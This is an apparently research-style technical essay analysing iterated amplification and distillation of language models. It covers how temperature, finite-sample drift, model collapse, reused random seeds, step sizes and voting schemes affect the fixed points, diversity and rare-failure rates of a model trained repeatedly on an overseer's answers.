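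Many recent systems use *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. These systems usually also use reverse KL, so either choice could explain their narrow output. Zucchet and Linderman separated the effects of the two choices by training a small Qwen3 model with each combination. Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it for every teacher. The choice of KL affected entropy two to three times as much as the choice of who wrote the answers, and having the student write them raised entropy slightly.

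### When the teacher is a copy of the student

Amplification more closely resembles *self-distillation*, where the teacher is the student with extra information, such as a correct solution. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL, because each loss of variety in the student also narrowed the next teacher. It also collapsed when the teacher was always the newest version of the student. A running average of recent versions prevented the collapse, which may be another benefit of the averaging in the 2018 experiments. But mixing old and new policies doesn't move the fixed points of a round, so averaging may only delay the collapse.

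*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) explains how common answers can displace rarer ones that are just as correct. The teacher receives a sampled correct answer, usually a common one, and gives higher scores to answers that resemble it.

For example, suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a demonstration of either answer multiplies the teacher's odds on that answer by four. Under reverse KL, the best student averages the teacher's log-odds over the demonstrations, where an answer with probability p has log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). The first answer is demonstrated 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the first answer's log-odds rise by (0.6 − 0.4) × log 4, and its probability becomes 0.66. If each new student then serves as the next teacher, that probability rises to 0.76, 0.86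 and 0.95 over the next three rounds.

When reinforcement learning penalizes moving away from the starting policy, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on that answer's reward. A 60/40 starting split between two equally rewarded answers therefore stays 60/40.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on a task of finding paths through graphs. Self-distillation did well with a single attempt per graph, but further attempts rarely solved graphs that the first had missed. It failed completely on a harder set that required routes the model had neglected in training.

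### Low temperature and the human who only relays

Chatbots often sample at a *temperature* τ below 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two possible answers, this divides the log-odds by τ, so τ = 0.5 doubles them.

If the human only relays what one copy says, then T(p) = p, and every policy is fixed when D copies exactly. But if each round's model answers at τ = 0.5, the log-odds double every round, and a policy that starts at 0.60 goes to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. The policy becomes almost certain without anyone in the loop reasoning about the question. The only remaining fixed points are always yes, always no and ½, which is now unstable. At a temperature above 1, every policy strictly between 0 and 1 moves toward ½ instead.

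In the three-copy vote, a temperature of τ multiplies the slope at ½ by 1/τ, giving 1.5(1 − 2ε)/τ. For τ up to 1, stable fixed points exist on either side of ½ exactly when this slope is above 1, that is, when ε is below ½ − τ/3.

| Temperature | Misreport rate from which only ½ remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | 0.233 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.433 |

Sampling at temperature τ = 0.8 shifts the noise threshold as much as asking five copies instead of three. With three copies, ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, the stable fixed points are about 0.064 and 0.936, whereas exact copying (τ = 1) would lead every policy to ½.

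### Greedy decoding in the loop

Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature goes to zero. Suppose all three copies always say yes. The human then says yes with probability 1 − ε. If the misreport rate ε is below ½, yes is the most common answer, so the new model always says yes. The same argument works for no. "Always yes" and "always no" are therefore both fixed points for every ε below ½, even above 1/6, where noise had left only one fixed point.

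With greedy decoding, noise no longer erases the content of the answers. When ε = 0.2, exact copying takes a model from 0.9 down to ½, while greedy decoding takes it to 1. But greedy decoding also takes a model from 0.51 to 1 in a single round, and later rounds cannot reverse that.

Greedy decoding can also add a fixed point that contradicts the answer the human usually gives alone. Suppose the human answers alone 40% of the time, saying yes in 70% of those cases, and otherwise reports the copies' majority answer. With exact copying, every starting policy converges to a yes rate of about 0.84. With greedy decoding, if the copies always say no, the human says yes only 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the time, so the next model also always says no. To rule out this fixed point, the human would have to answer alone more than 71% of the time.

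For the contrarian human with a misreport rate of ε = 0.1, exact copying converges to ½, but greedy decoding restores the endless cycle between always yes and always no. If the decoder breaks ties with a coin toss, ½ is still a fixed point, but any other starting policy ends up in the cycle. If it breaks ties in favor of yes, there is no fixed point. At intermediate temperatures τ, the policy converges to ½ only if τ is above 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 here. At τ = 0.5, it eventually alternates between about 0.98 and 0.02.

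### Students that outperform noisy teachers

Sharpening the answers can also make a student more accurate than its teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict moves in human chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. They prove that exact copying can't outperform the best player in the data, because it reproduces the average of the players' move distributions, and an average can't score higher than its best member. Sampling at a low temperature can do better because it works like a majority vote among the players.

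For example, suppose a human knows the right one of ten answers but 80% of the time picks uniformly at random from all ten. The human is right 28% of the time and gives each wrong answer 8% of the time. A student that copies this distribution exactly is also right 28% of the time when sampled at temperature τ = 1. It is right 58% of the time at τ = 0.5, and it is always right with greedy decoding.

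The chess models followed this pattern. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players, probably because stronger players' moves vary less and contain fewer scattered mistakes to remove. In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions, where it presumably avoided a blunder.

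Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated 100 experts, each correct on 20% of the facts, with independent errors on the rest. A model trained on the experts' texts was over 80% accurate with greedy decoding, but only roughly as accurate as the experts when sampled at temperature 1.

Limited capacity can remove errors too. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, studied strong models that learn from weaker ones. Under reverse KL, they prove that

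KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, teacher) − KL(student, teacher).

The student's advantage is thus at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher, provided the student can represent the truth and any mixture of two policies it can represent.

Suppose the right probability of yes is 0.9 for two wordings of the same question, but the teacher says 0.95 for one and 0.7 for the other. A student that must give both wordings the same answer averages the log-odds and gets 0.87. Measured with natural logarithms, the teacher's average error is 0.068 and the student's is 0.004. The difference, 0.064, is exactly the average disagreement between the student and the teacher. A student that could fit each wording separately would copy both mistakes, so its average error would also be 0.068.

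Reverse KL may not be essential here. In synthetic experiments, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that the student's gain also roughly equaled the disagreement under forward KL. The assumption that the student can represent the truth is more doubtful for amplification, because nobody knows whether any model can represent Hugh's considered judgment.

More recent work suggests that some students improve with little help from the teacher. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested whether teachers gave the right signals on the final answers to math problems. A teacher with 4 billion parameters discouraged 20% of the student's correct answers and encouraged 41% of its wrong ones. The largest teacher, with 235 billion parameters, discouraged almost every answer, so its signals were wrong about half the time. Yet a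 student trained only on answers with misleading signals improved about as much as one trained on all the answers.

Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and applied the same fixed penalty to the fifth of the student's tokens that it had considered least likely. The student again improved about as much. Making the penalty larger where the student was more uncertain raised a small model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, from 13% to 49%, compared with 32% with a teacher. This resembles the human who only relays, because the overseer contributes nothing and the training rule alone changes the policy.

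Unlike lowering the temperature, though, this didn't narrow the model to a few approaches. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 40% to 80%. Ding and Zhang's explanation is that the penalties suppress very unlikely tokens and spread their probability among several plausible ones. This is encouraging for amplification because it means a training rule can remove mistakes without making the model settle on a single answer.

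### Removing errors and removing disagreement

Greedy decoding removes errors when a question has a right answer and the overseer gives it more often than any other single answer. With many possible answers, this can hold even for an overseer who is usually wrong, as with the experts who knew a fifth of the facts. On a yes/no question, the overseer has to be right more than half the time, because all the errors fall on the same wrong answer. If the right answer is yes and the overseer says yes 30% of the time, greedy decoding always answers no, which raises the error rate from 70% to 100%.

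For a vote to remove errors, they also have to be independent. Abreu and colleagues point out that nonexperts often share misconceptions, which a vote can't remove. Their remedy is training data in which experts write more about what they know. With enough such experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Amplification doesn't have this variety of experts, because every copy imitates the same human. Copies of Hugh can outvote an occasional slip, but not a false belief he consistently holds. The closest equivalent would be for Hugh to decline questions he doesn't understand and for the trainers to leave those refusals out of the data.

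If the 60/40 split on the ventilator reflects two serious moral positions, greedy decoding never outputs the minority position, even though the 40% who say no weren't making a mistake that more votes would correct. In chess, by contrast, a player who always chooses the same one of two equally good moves usually loses nothing.

Slips and disagreement can produce the same training data, so the trainers can't tell them apart from the loss. They would have to check separately whether the split persists once the human has seen the best argument for each side.

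The effect of sharpening also depends on when it happens. Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature only when their finished models played, and never trained a model on those games. Amplification could likewise copy exactly between rounds and lower the temperature only for the final user. The fixed points would then remain those of T, and the trainers could still see the 60/40 split. But exact copying does not protect the three-copy vote from noise. If the human misreports one vote in five, the policy goes to ½ on every question, leaving no majority to sharpen. Sharpening in every round would be better for the question of whether 91 is prime, provided that the first model is right more often than not. For the ventilator question, it would turn a small initial majority into a unanimous verdict.

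## Drift from finite samples

A learner trained with log loss on a finite sample of the overseer's answers copies the sample's frequencies, which differ a little from the overseer's answer distribution. Drift is the change in the policy caused by this difference alone. With unlimited data, the learner would copy the overseer's distribution exactly, so there would be no drift.

If the overseer answers yes 60% of the time and the trainers collect 1,000 answers, the share of yes answers in the sample typically differs from 60% by only about 1.5 percentage points. But the next overseer consults copies of a model that already has this error, and the next sample adds another.

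### When the human only relays

If a human asks one copy of the model a yes/no question and repeats its answer, the amplified overseer says yes with the same probability p as the model, so T(p) = p. Each round, the trainers collect N answers, X of which are yes, and the new model says yes with probability p′ = X/N.

The expected value of X is Np, so the expected value of p′ is p, and the expected yes rate stays at its starting value after any number of rounds. Individual training runs still spread out. With a starting rate of 0.6 and N = 1,000, the standard deviation of the yes rate across runs is 1.5 percentage points after one round, 4.9 after ten and 15 after a hundred.

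The spread within a policy shrinks at the same time. A useful measure is p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two answers from the same model differ. The sample share has variance p(1 − p)/N, and therefore

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/N = (1 − 1/N) · p(1 − p).

Each round reduces the expected spread by a fraction 1/N. For N = 1,000, the spread halves about every 693 rounds and approaches zero. The yes rate must therefore end at 0 or 1, where every sample is unanimous and the rate can no longer change. Since the expected yes rate stays constant, the probability of ending at 1 equals the starting rate. A model that starts at 0.6 ends up always answering yes in 60% of runs and always answering no in the other 40%. For N = 1,000, a standard approximation gives an average of about 1,350 rounds to reach either endpoint.

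The same holds for any number of possible answers. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), a survey of research on models trained on their own output, reports that such a loop ends on a single outcome, and that the chance of ending on a given outcome equals its original probability. In the speech example, with a thousand good opening lines at 0.09% each and "I don't know" at 10%, a sample of 1,000 answers misses any given line with probability 0.41, so about 400 of the good lines disappear in the first round. A human who only relays answers can't bring them back. Each run eventually settles on one answer, which is "I don't know" in a tenth of runs.

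Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. In their Wright–Fisher model, a population carries N copies of a gene in two variants, and each copy in the next generation comes from a randomly chosen copy in the present one. One variant eventually takes over, even if neither helps its carriers. *Words as alleles* (2010) applies this neutral model to language and finds that it can account for the S-shaped curve of new forms replacing old ones. So if an answer's frequency rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near 100%, that doesn't by itself show that the overseer favors the answer.

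Drift also moves the model away from the contrarian's fixed point at ½. A contrarian who never misreports replaces p with 1 − p. This leaves the spread, p(1 − p), unchanged, so sampling again reduces the expected spread by a fraction 1/N each round. The model eventually alternates between always answering yes and always answering no.

### Fresh answers from the human

Now let the human answer alone 5% of the time, saying yes in 70% of those cases, and otherwise relay. With own-answer rate α = 0.05 and unaided yes rate r = 0.7,

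T(p) = αr + (1 − α)p.

Without sampling noise, the policy converges to 0.7. With 1,000 answers per round, it wanders around 0.7 indefinitely.

To find how far the policy wanders, let V be its stationary variance, and let m = T(p) be the overseer's yes rate in a given round. The new policy differs from 0.7 for two reasons.

1. The overseer's rate m varies because p does. Its variance is (1 − α)²V, since T multiplies every distance from r by 1 − α.
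2. The sample varies around m, with variance m(1 − m)/N. The average of m(1 − m) is r(1 − r) minus the variance of m, which gives [r(1 − r) − (1 − α)²V]/N.

In the settled state, the two parts must add up to V again. Solving for V gives

V = r(1 − r) / [N − (N − 1)(1 − α)²].

With the numbers above, V is 0.21/98.4, or about 0.0021, and the standard deviation is 4.6 points. Sampling in a single round contributes only 1.4 points. The rest is sampling error from earlier rounds. The loop removes 5% of this error each round, so an error takes about 14 rounds to halve.

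| Own-answer rate (α) | Human's own answers per round | Standard deviation of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 26 points |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 points |
| 0.05 | 50 | 4.6 points |
| 0.2 | 200 | 2.4 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

When α is small, the formula is close to r(1 − r)/(2αN + 1). The eventual size of the drift then depends almost entirely on αN, the number of new answers the human gives per round. Ten thousand answers per round with an own-answer rate of 0.005 lead to the same 4.6 points as a thousand answers with a rate of 0.05. Collecting more relayed answers without more of the human's own slows the drift but barely changes its eventual size.

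In the 2018 algorithm of Christiano and colleagues, H′, a model of the human, produces most of the training answers. If H′ has learned the human's unaided yes rate from 100 recorded answers, that rate is off by about 4.6 percentage points. Even if H′ then generates a million answers per round, the policy will settle very precisely around the wrong value. Only recording new answers from the human corrects this kind of error.

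A similar formula covers other overseers near a stable fixed point p*. If λ is the slope of T there, the old errors shrink by the factor λ each round, and for large N

V ≈ p*(1 − p*) / [N(1 − λ²)].

| Human (N = 1,000) | Fixed point | Slope λ | One round's sampling | Long-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-copy vote, ε = 0.05 | 0.941 | 0.3 | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Contrarian, ε = 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |
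| Three-copy vote, ε = 0.15 | 0.689 | 0.9 | 1.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Answers alone 5% of the time, otherwise relays | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.4 points | 4.6 points |

A majority vote with few misreports hardly drifts, because it corrects most of each sampling error in the next round. Drift is a greater concern when the human's answers closely follow the copies' answers, in either direction.

### Chains of Bayesian learners

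The learner in these calculations has no bias toward particular patterns, but a neural network learns some patterns from less data than others. If this bias affects every round, its effects could accumulate just as sampling error does.

Linguists have studied this as *iterated learning*, in which people learn a behavior from others who learned it the same way. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews simulations in which each learner hears only a sample of the previous learner's language. Languages that start as random pairings of signals and meanings become regular over successive learners, because a learner can pick up a rule from any example of it but can learn an arbitrary pairing only by hearing that pairing.

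Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, asked what such chains converge to if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, a probability for every possible language. After hearing some data, the learner updates these probabilities, chooses a language and produces data for the next learner. The chain's long-run behavior depends on how learners use the updated probabilities to choose a language.

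If learners *sample*, picking each language with its updated probability, the chain converges to the prior. Suppose one speaker's language is a random draw from the prior. The data then have exactly the distribution that the next learner expected before hearing anything, so the learner's updated probabilities, averaged over the data, equal the prior. The next speaker's language is therefore also a draw from the prior, which means the prior is stationary. Convergence also requires that the chain can eventually get from any language to any other. The amount of data per learner affects only how long convergence takes.

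Learners who *maximize*, always choosing the most probable language, can favor a language much more than the prior does. Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages in which each learner hears one word for one object. Suppose the languages agree on half of the objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language 60%. In the long run, learners who sample speak the first language 60% of the time, while learners who maximize speak it 95% of the time. With sampling, each learner closes about three fifths of the remaining gap to 60%.

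For maximizers, the result is the same for any prior between 50% and 95%, so one can't infer how strong a preference is from the outcome. Maximizing can also hide a preference. If the two languages never agree, then by the same formula each appears half the time, even if the prior probability of the first is 90%.

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, argue that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases in this way. An earlier conference version by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths gives a small example in which a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes and is fully regular if all the meanings share a class. The learners slightly prefer regularity, which gives the four fully regular languages a combined prior of 2.3%. In the long run, learners who maximize speak one of these four languages 58% of the time if they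 hear ten examples and 84% of the time if they hear three. The exaggeration is stronger with less data because the preference then determines more of the language.

Griffiths and Kalish point out that one can interpret training a neural network by gradient descent as a form of maximizing. That would make exaggeration the more relevant case for distillation, though the parallel is loose. Dediu (2009) found that the difference between maximizers and samplers disappears in populations more complex than one teacher and one learner, where both behave more like samplers. Amplification uses many copies, but they all come from one trained model, so a chain with one teacher and one learner at each step may still describe it better.

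Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, link these chains to drift. Their learners estimate how often an object goes by the first of two names. After hearing that name x times out of N, one type of learner adopts the estimate

(x + a/2)/(N + a),

where a measures the strength of the prior. This is a weighted average of the observed frequency and ½, so the learner behaves like a human who answers alone with probability a/(N + a) and then tosses a coin. The resulting chain is exactly the Wright–Fisher model with mutation, in which a gene copy occasionally switches variants.

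A learner's prior counts as a fixed number of answers, a, however large the sample is. Increasing N therefore weakens the prior's pull toward ½ about as much as it reduces the noise, and the policy wanders just as far, but more slowly. If a is below about 1, the policy spends most of its time near always using one name or always using the other. By contrast, a human who answers alone 5% of the time contributes more new answers as N grows, so a larger N does reduce how far the policy drifts.

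Reali and Griffiths also ran chains with people, who learned names for objects and passed them on. The first generation's answers showed no preference for consistent naming, but the preference was obvious after a few generations. Similarly, testing a learner after one round of distillation could reveal no problem even if its preferences dominate after twenty rounds.

### How fast the samples would have to grow

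A chain of learners can preserve what the first learner knew if the amount of data per round keeps growing. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang prove that a chain of Bayesian learners can keep a language forever, with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the sample for the t-th learner grows in proportion to log t. This works because the learners choose from a finite list of languages, so a mistake becomes very unlikely once the samples are large enough to tell the languages apart.

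A yes rate can take any value between 0 and 1, so small errors always remain possible, and the number of samples per round has to grow faster. For the human who only relays answers, with N_t answers in round t, the expected spread after many rounds is the starting spread times the product of the factors 1 − 1/N_t. This product stays above zero only if the sum of 1/N_t is finite. Growth in proportion to t is slightly too slow for this, but growth like t² is enough. Chazelle and Wang's bound for learning normal distributions, where the unknown is also continuous, grows slightly faster than t.

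If the first round uses 1,000 answers, the second 4,000, the third 9,000 and so on, a policy that starts at 0.6 stays within about 0.02 of that value in a typical run. But the hundredth round alone would need ten million answers.

### Models retrained on their own output

Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have studied a closely related problem called *model collapse*, the loss of quality or variety that results when text and images made by models end up in the training data of later models. Most of the theory distinguishes two procedures. Under *replacement*, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Under *accumulation*, each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

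Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, summarize the results for a model that fits a normal distribution to n data points per round. Under replacement, the fitted variance goes to zero. Under accumulation, the expected variance never falls below a fraction

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of the original, which is 98% for n = 100.

Suppose the human only relays the model's answers, and the trainers begin with N answers from the starting policy, add N new ones each round, and fit the model to all of them. The k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the data when it is added, so it multiplies the expected value of p(1 − p) by 1 − 1/(Nk²). The product of these factors over all k is sin(π/√N)/(π/√N). For N = 1,000, the expected value of p(1 − p) never falls below 99.8% of its starting value, and the policy typically ends up within two percentage points of where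 it started. Letting the batches grow like t² limits drift equally well, but this method needs only N new answers each round.

Accumulating answers also slows down wanted changes. If the human answers alone 5% of the time, a model trained only on the latest answers halves its distance from 0.7 in about 14 rounds, while a model trained on all answers so far takes more than a million. This is a serious drawback for amplification because the first model answers at random or nearly so, and its answers would remain in the data.

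Many trainers keep only the best of a model's outputs, judged by comparison with reference data. Qiao and colleagues study this filtering in hospitals and banks, which can't pool their records and so compare the outputs with a narrow local sample. If each round keeps only the outputs closest to such a sample, the variance falls to zero as a power law, even under accumulation. An overseer who discards unusual answers would have a similar effect, whether or not those answers were wrong.

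Another remedy is to keep adding real data. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyze models that train on real data and each other's output, where λ_s is the weight of the synthetic data relative to the real data. With one model and one yes/no question, their setup reduces to the own-answer formula with α = 1/(1 + λ_s), so an own-answer rate of 0.05 corresponds to 19 synthetic answers for every real one. For general models, they assume that a fixed point exists and prove that retraining converges to it if it starts close enough and the synthetic data's influence, multiplied along the connections between models, is weak enough. The theorem covers training on exact distributions, without sampling noise.

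Amplification differs from all these loops because the human contributes work between one model and the next, which usually makes some policies stable and keeps the drift around them small. When a model trains on its own raw output, nothing opposes the drift, as in the case where the human only relays. The goals also differ, since research on collapse treats the original data as the standard and any departure from them as a loss, whereas amplification is supposed to depart from its first model.

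The two problems are the same for any question where the human has nothing to add. Amplification is then a self-consuming loop, in which the model trains on its own outputs. The usual remedy is to add real data, but that isn't possible here because people don't know the correct answers.

### Replayed random numbers

The variance formulas assume that the N answers are independent draws. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows how easily software can violate this assumption and how much damage can result.

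In one experiment, StableLM-2-1.6B, a small language model, was repeatedly trained on its own text. In each generation the model continued 4,200 passages, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on these. With the random seed set to 42 in every generation, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 within three generations. When the seed changed with each generation and everything else stayed the same, the share was still 0.95.

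At each step, the sampling software draws a random number for every entry in the model's vocabulary and emits the entry with the largest ratio of probability to random number, so an unusually small random number gives an entry a large advantage. If the trainers use one seed for the whole batch, every request receives the same random numbers, and the same entries have an advantage at the same position in thousands of unrelated texts. Training then makes these entries more probable, and if the next generation reuses the seed, they have the advantage again.

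Liu and Han describe this with a formula in which an entry with probability p and random number x wins in a share exp(−x(1 − p)/p) of the requests. Averaged over all values of x, this share is p, so the problem can't be detected from a single request. But an entry with probability 0.05 and the small value x = 0.1 wins in 15% of the requests. If training copied this share exactly and the same x returned each time, the next shares would be 57%, 93% and 99%. With a new x in each generation, the errors would tend to cancel, as in ordinary drift.

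The collapse required both sharing and reuse.

| Seed | Shared by the whole batch | Reused every generation | Unique four-word sequences after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 42 | Yes | Yes | 0.152 |
| New shared seed each generation | Yes | No | 0.955 |
| Fixed seed for each request | No | Yes | 0.998 |
| New seed for each request and generation | No | No | 0.999 |

Seven models from five families collapsed to between 0.045 and 0.38 under the reused shared seed, but none collapsed with separate seeds. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed after three generations, the StableLM model recovered most of its variety, but 46% of its texts still contained the phrase that had come to dominate its output.

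Most of these results rest on a single training run per condition, and the effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7. Even with separate seeds, three of eight models became incoherent within three generations, although their four-word sequences stayed varied. Still, the results suggest that some fast collapses in earlier experiments may have come from the sampling software, and Liu and Han found the pattern in one published pipeline. That pipeline sent 64 identical prompts at a time with a shared seed configuration, and three quarters of the texts in one of its released datasets occur between 54 and 60 times each.

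Identical prompts are a particular danger in amplification, where a human may ask several copies the same question. With one shared seed, all three copies in a vote give the same reply, so the vote corrects no errors, as with cached answers. A thousand training answers that relay replies to one question would likewise amount to a single draw. The policy would jump to always yes or always no in one round, instead of drifting there over a thousand rounds.

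### Training in small steps

Christiano and colleagues trained X continuously instead of in separate rounds. A simple model of continuous training updates the policy after each answer. If y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the update is

p ← p + η(y − p),

where η is the *step size*. The answer y comes from an overseer who consults the current model, so on average each step moves the policy by η(T(p) − p). This is an example of *stochastic approximation*, a method for finding the solution of an equation from noisy measurements, which the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951. The equation here is T(p) − p = 0, and its solutions are the fixed points.

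With a constant step size, the policy never stops moving. Near a stable fixed point with slope λ, its variance is approximately

V ≈ η · p*(1 − p*) / [2(1 − λ)].

For the human who answers alone 5% of the time, a step size of 0.001 gives a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same as with rounds of 1,000 answers. With a step size of η, the policy reflects roughly the last 1/η answers. Dividing η by ten divides the standard deviation by about three, but the policy then needs ten times as many answers to approach the fixed point.

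Step sizes that shrink over time can remove the drift. Robbins and Monro gave two conditions for this. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the policy can reach a fixed point from any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise eventually dies out. Steps of 1/t, where t counts the answers so far, satisfy both. For a single yes/no question with a continuous T, the policy then converges to a fixed point. With many interacting questions, the average motion may cycle, so convergence needs further conditions.

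With steps of 1/t, the policy is the plain average of all past answers, as in accumulation, and converges just as slowly. For the human who mostly relays, the distance to 0.7 shrinks only like t^(−0.05). Steps of 20/t, initially capped at 1, make it shrink like 1/t. Even then, reducing the standard deviation to one percentage point takes about 840,000 answers, of which about 42,000 are the human's own. Asking the same human directly, without any model, would achieve this precision with 2,100 answers. The loop is inefficient because relayed answers mostly repeat the model's earlier output.

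The choice between constant and shrinking steps matters more if there are several stable fixed points. For example, the three-copy vote with a misreport rate of 0.15 has stable points at 0.311 and 0.689, separated by an unstable point at ½. With a constant step size, a run of unusual answers eventually moves the policy past ½ and toward the other stable point. A diffusion approximation, which treats the small steps as continuous random motion, gives the average number of answers this takes.

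| Step size | Answers before the policy crosses to the other stable point |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 10,000 |
| 0.001 | About 5 million |
| 0.0001 | About 10²² |

The waiting time grows exponentially in 1/η. At a step size of 0.01, the model would keep switching its answer to the question, and its current answer would be weak evidence of where it started. At 0.0001, no training run will last long enough for a crossing. In a fairly narrow range between these step sizes, the policy looks settled for a long time and then switches sides, although nothing about the human has changed.

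If the steps shrink during training, crossings become rarer, and eventually the policy stays near one stable point for good. Random variation among the early answers, when the steps are still large, can determine which point. This is one way lock-in can happen, and trainers would have to repeat the run with different random seeds to find out whether it did.

### When repeated retraining must converge

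A more general theory of such loops goes by the name of *performative prediction*, which covers any model whose predictions change the data it later trains on. Traffic forecasts that alter drivers' routes are one example, and a model that the overseer consults is another. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced this theory in 2020, proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

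- The loss has curvature of at least g everywhere, so that each round has one clear best model.
- The gradient of the loss changes by at most b for each unit of change in the model or the data.
- A unit of change in the model shifts the distribution of the data by at most s, as measured by how far probability has to move.

If s is below g/b, each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sb/g, so retraining converges from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues gave examples in which retraining fails to converge when the loss is convex but has no positive minimum curvature, or when s reaches g/b.

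For a yes/no question, suppose the learner reports a yes rate q and has loss ½(q − y)² on each stored answer y. Then g and b are both 1, and s is the steepest slope of T, so the theorem requires this slope to be below 1 in absolute value. This is the contraction condition again, which the three-copy vote meets only for misreport rates above 1/6. At lower rates, the theorem gives no guarantee, and it couldn't give one because there are several stable points.

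Under log loss, the best yes rate for any set of answers is the same, so the loop behaves identically. But the theorem no longer covers the whole range of policies, because the gradient of log loss changes without limit as the model's yes rate approaches 0 or 1. Training can therefore still work when the theorem's conditions don't hold. A more serious gap is that a neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. Wei and colleagues assume the curvature only near the fixed point, which is more plausible, but they no longer guarantee convergence from every starting point.

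The basic theorem also assumes that each round fits the true distribution of answers. With a fixed number of samples per round, the contraction moves the policy toward the stable point, but sampling error keeps moving it away. In the example of the human who answers alone 5% of the time, the slope of 0.95 meets the theorem's contraction condition, but the policy still varies with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

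## Rare failures in the answer distribution

An overseer that nearly always gives good answers can still occasionally give a disastrous one. If a hospital asks a thousand times how to save electricity, 999 answers might be sensible while one recommends switching off the ventilators. Whether training can tolerate such an overseer depends on how that one-in-a-thousand rate changes over many rounds.

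In 2016, Christiano called the task of lowering the failure rate *reliability amplification*. He treated an AI agent as a random draw from a distribution over policies. A *benign* policy behaves acceptably on every input, and the distribution is e-close to benign if some distribution over benign policies lies within total variation distance e of it. Roughly, each draw gives an aligned agent with probability 1 − e and an adversary with probability e. The goal is to use many such draws to build an agent that is about as capable but much closer to benign.

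Combining agents to make them more capable also makes rare failures more common. If a decision fails whenever any of the ten others it depends on fails, and each of those independently fails 1% of the time, the decision fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the time. If agents are combined this way for four rounds, a failure rate of 0.01% rises to 0.1%, 1%, 9.5% and then 63%.

Christiano proposes reducing these failures by having three agents vote. They discuss the problem, and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves any proposals it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If all three agents are aligned, the result is fine. If two or more are adversaries, the group probably fails, but the chance of having that many adversaries is only about 3e², where e is the chance that any one agent is an adversary. With exactly one adversary, choosing at random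 among the three proposals would fail a third of the time, making the overall failure rate about e again. The vote therefore helps only to the extent that aligned agents can recognize a good proposal better than chance.

### The failure-rate map

In the best case, two aligned agents always outvote one adversary. Suppose that three teams work on each question, that each team's human asks ten subquestions, and that a team fails if any of its ten replies is a failure. If the model's failure rate e is small, a team fails with probability of about 10e, and at least two of the three teams fail with probability of about 3 × (10e)² = 300e². Let δ be the human's own failure rate, meaning failures that happen after the vote and that nothing corrects. If the next model copies the result exactly, its failure rate is

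e′ ≈ δ + 300e².

Setting e′ = e gives the fixed points

e = (1 ± √(1 − 1200δ)) / 600.

For δ = 0.05%, the two fixed points are about 0.061% and 0.27%. The slope of the map is 600e, which is 0.37 at the lower point and 1.63 at the upper one, so the lower point is stable and the upper one is a threshold. Without the approximation, the threshold is 0.29%, and there is also a stable fixed point at 100%.

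By the exact formula, a failure rate that starts at 0.25% falls to 0.23%, 0.20%, 0.17% and 0.13% in the first four rounds and continues down toward 0.061%. A failure rate that starts at 0.35% rises to 0.40%, 0.50%, 0.73%, 1.5%, 5.3% and 38% in the first six rounds, and in the seventh the model fails almost every time.

If δ is above 1/1200, or about 0.083%, the square root has no real value and there is no low stable failure rate. The rate can still stay low for many rounds before it climbs. With δ = 0.1%, a model that starts with no failures has a failure rate of 0.28% after ten rounds, 2.3% after 15 and almost 100% after 18. Someone who stopped checking after ten rounds would probably conclude that the failure rate was under control.

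### Voting on each reply

These limits depend heavily on where the vote comes. Suppose that a single human asks the same ten subquestions but puts each one to three copies and takes the majority. That uses 30 calls to the model, as before. Each reply now fails with probability of about 3e², so

e′ ≈ δ + 30e².

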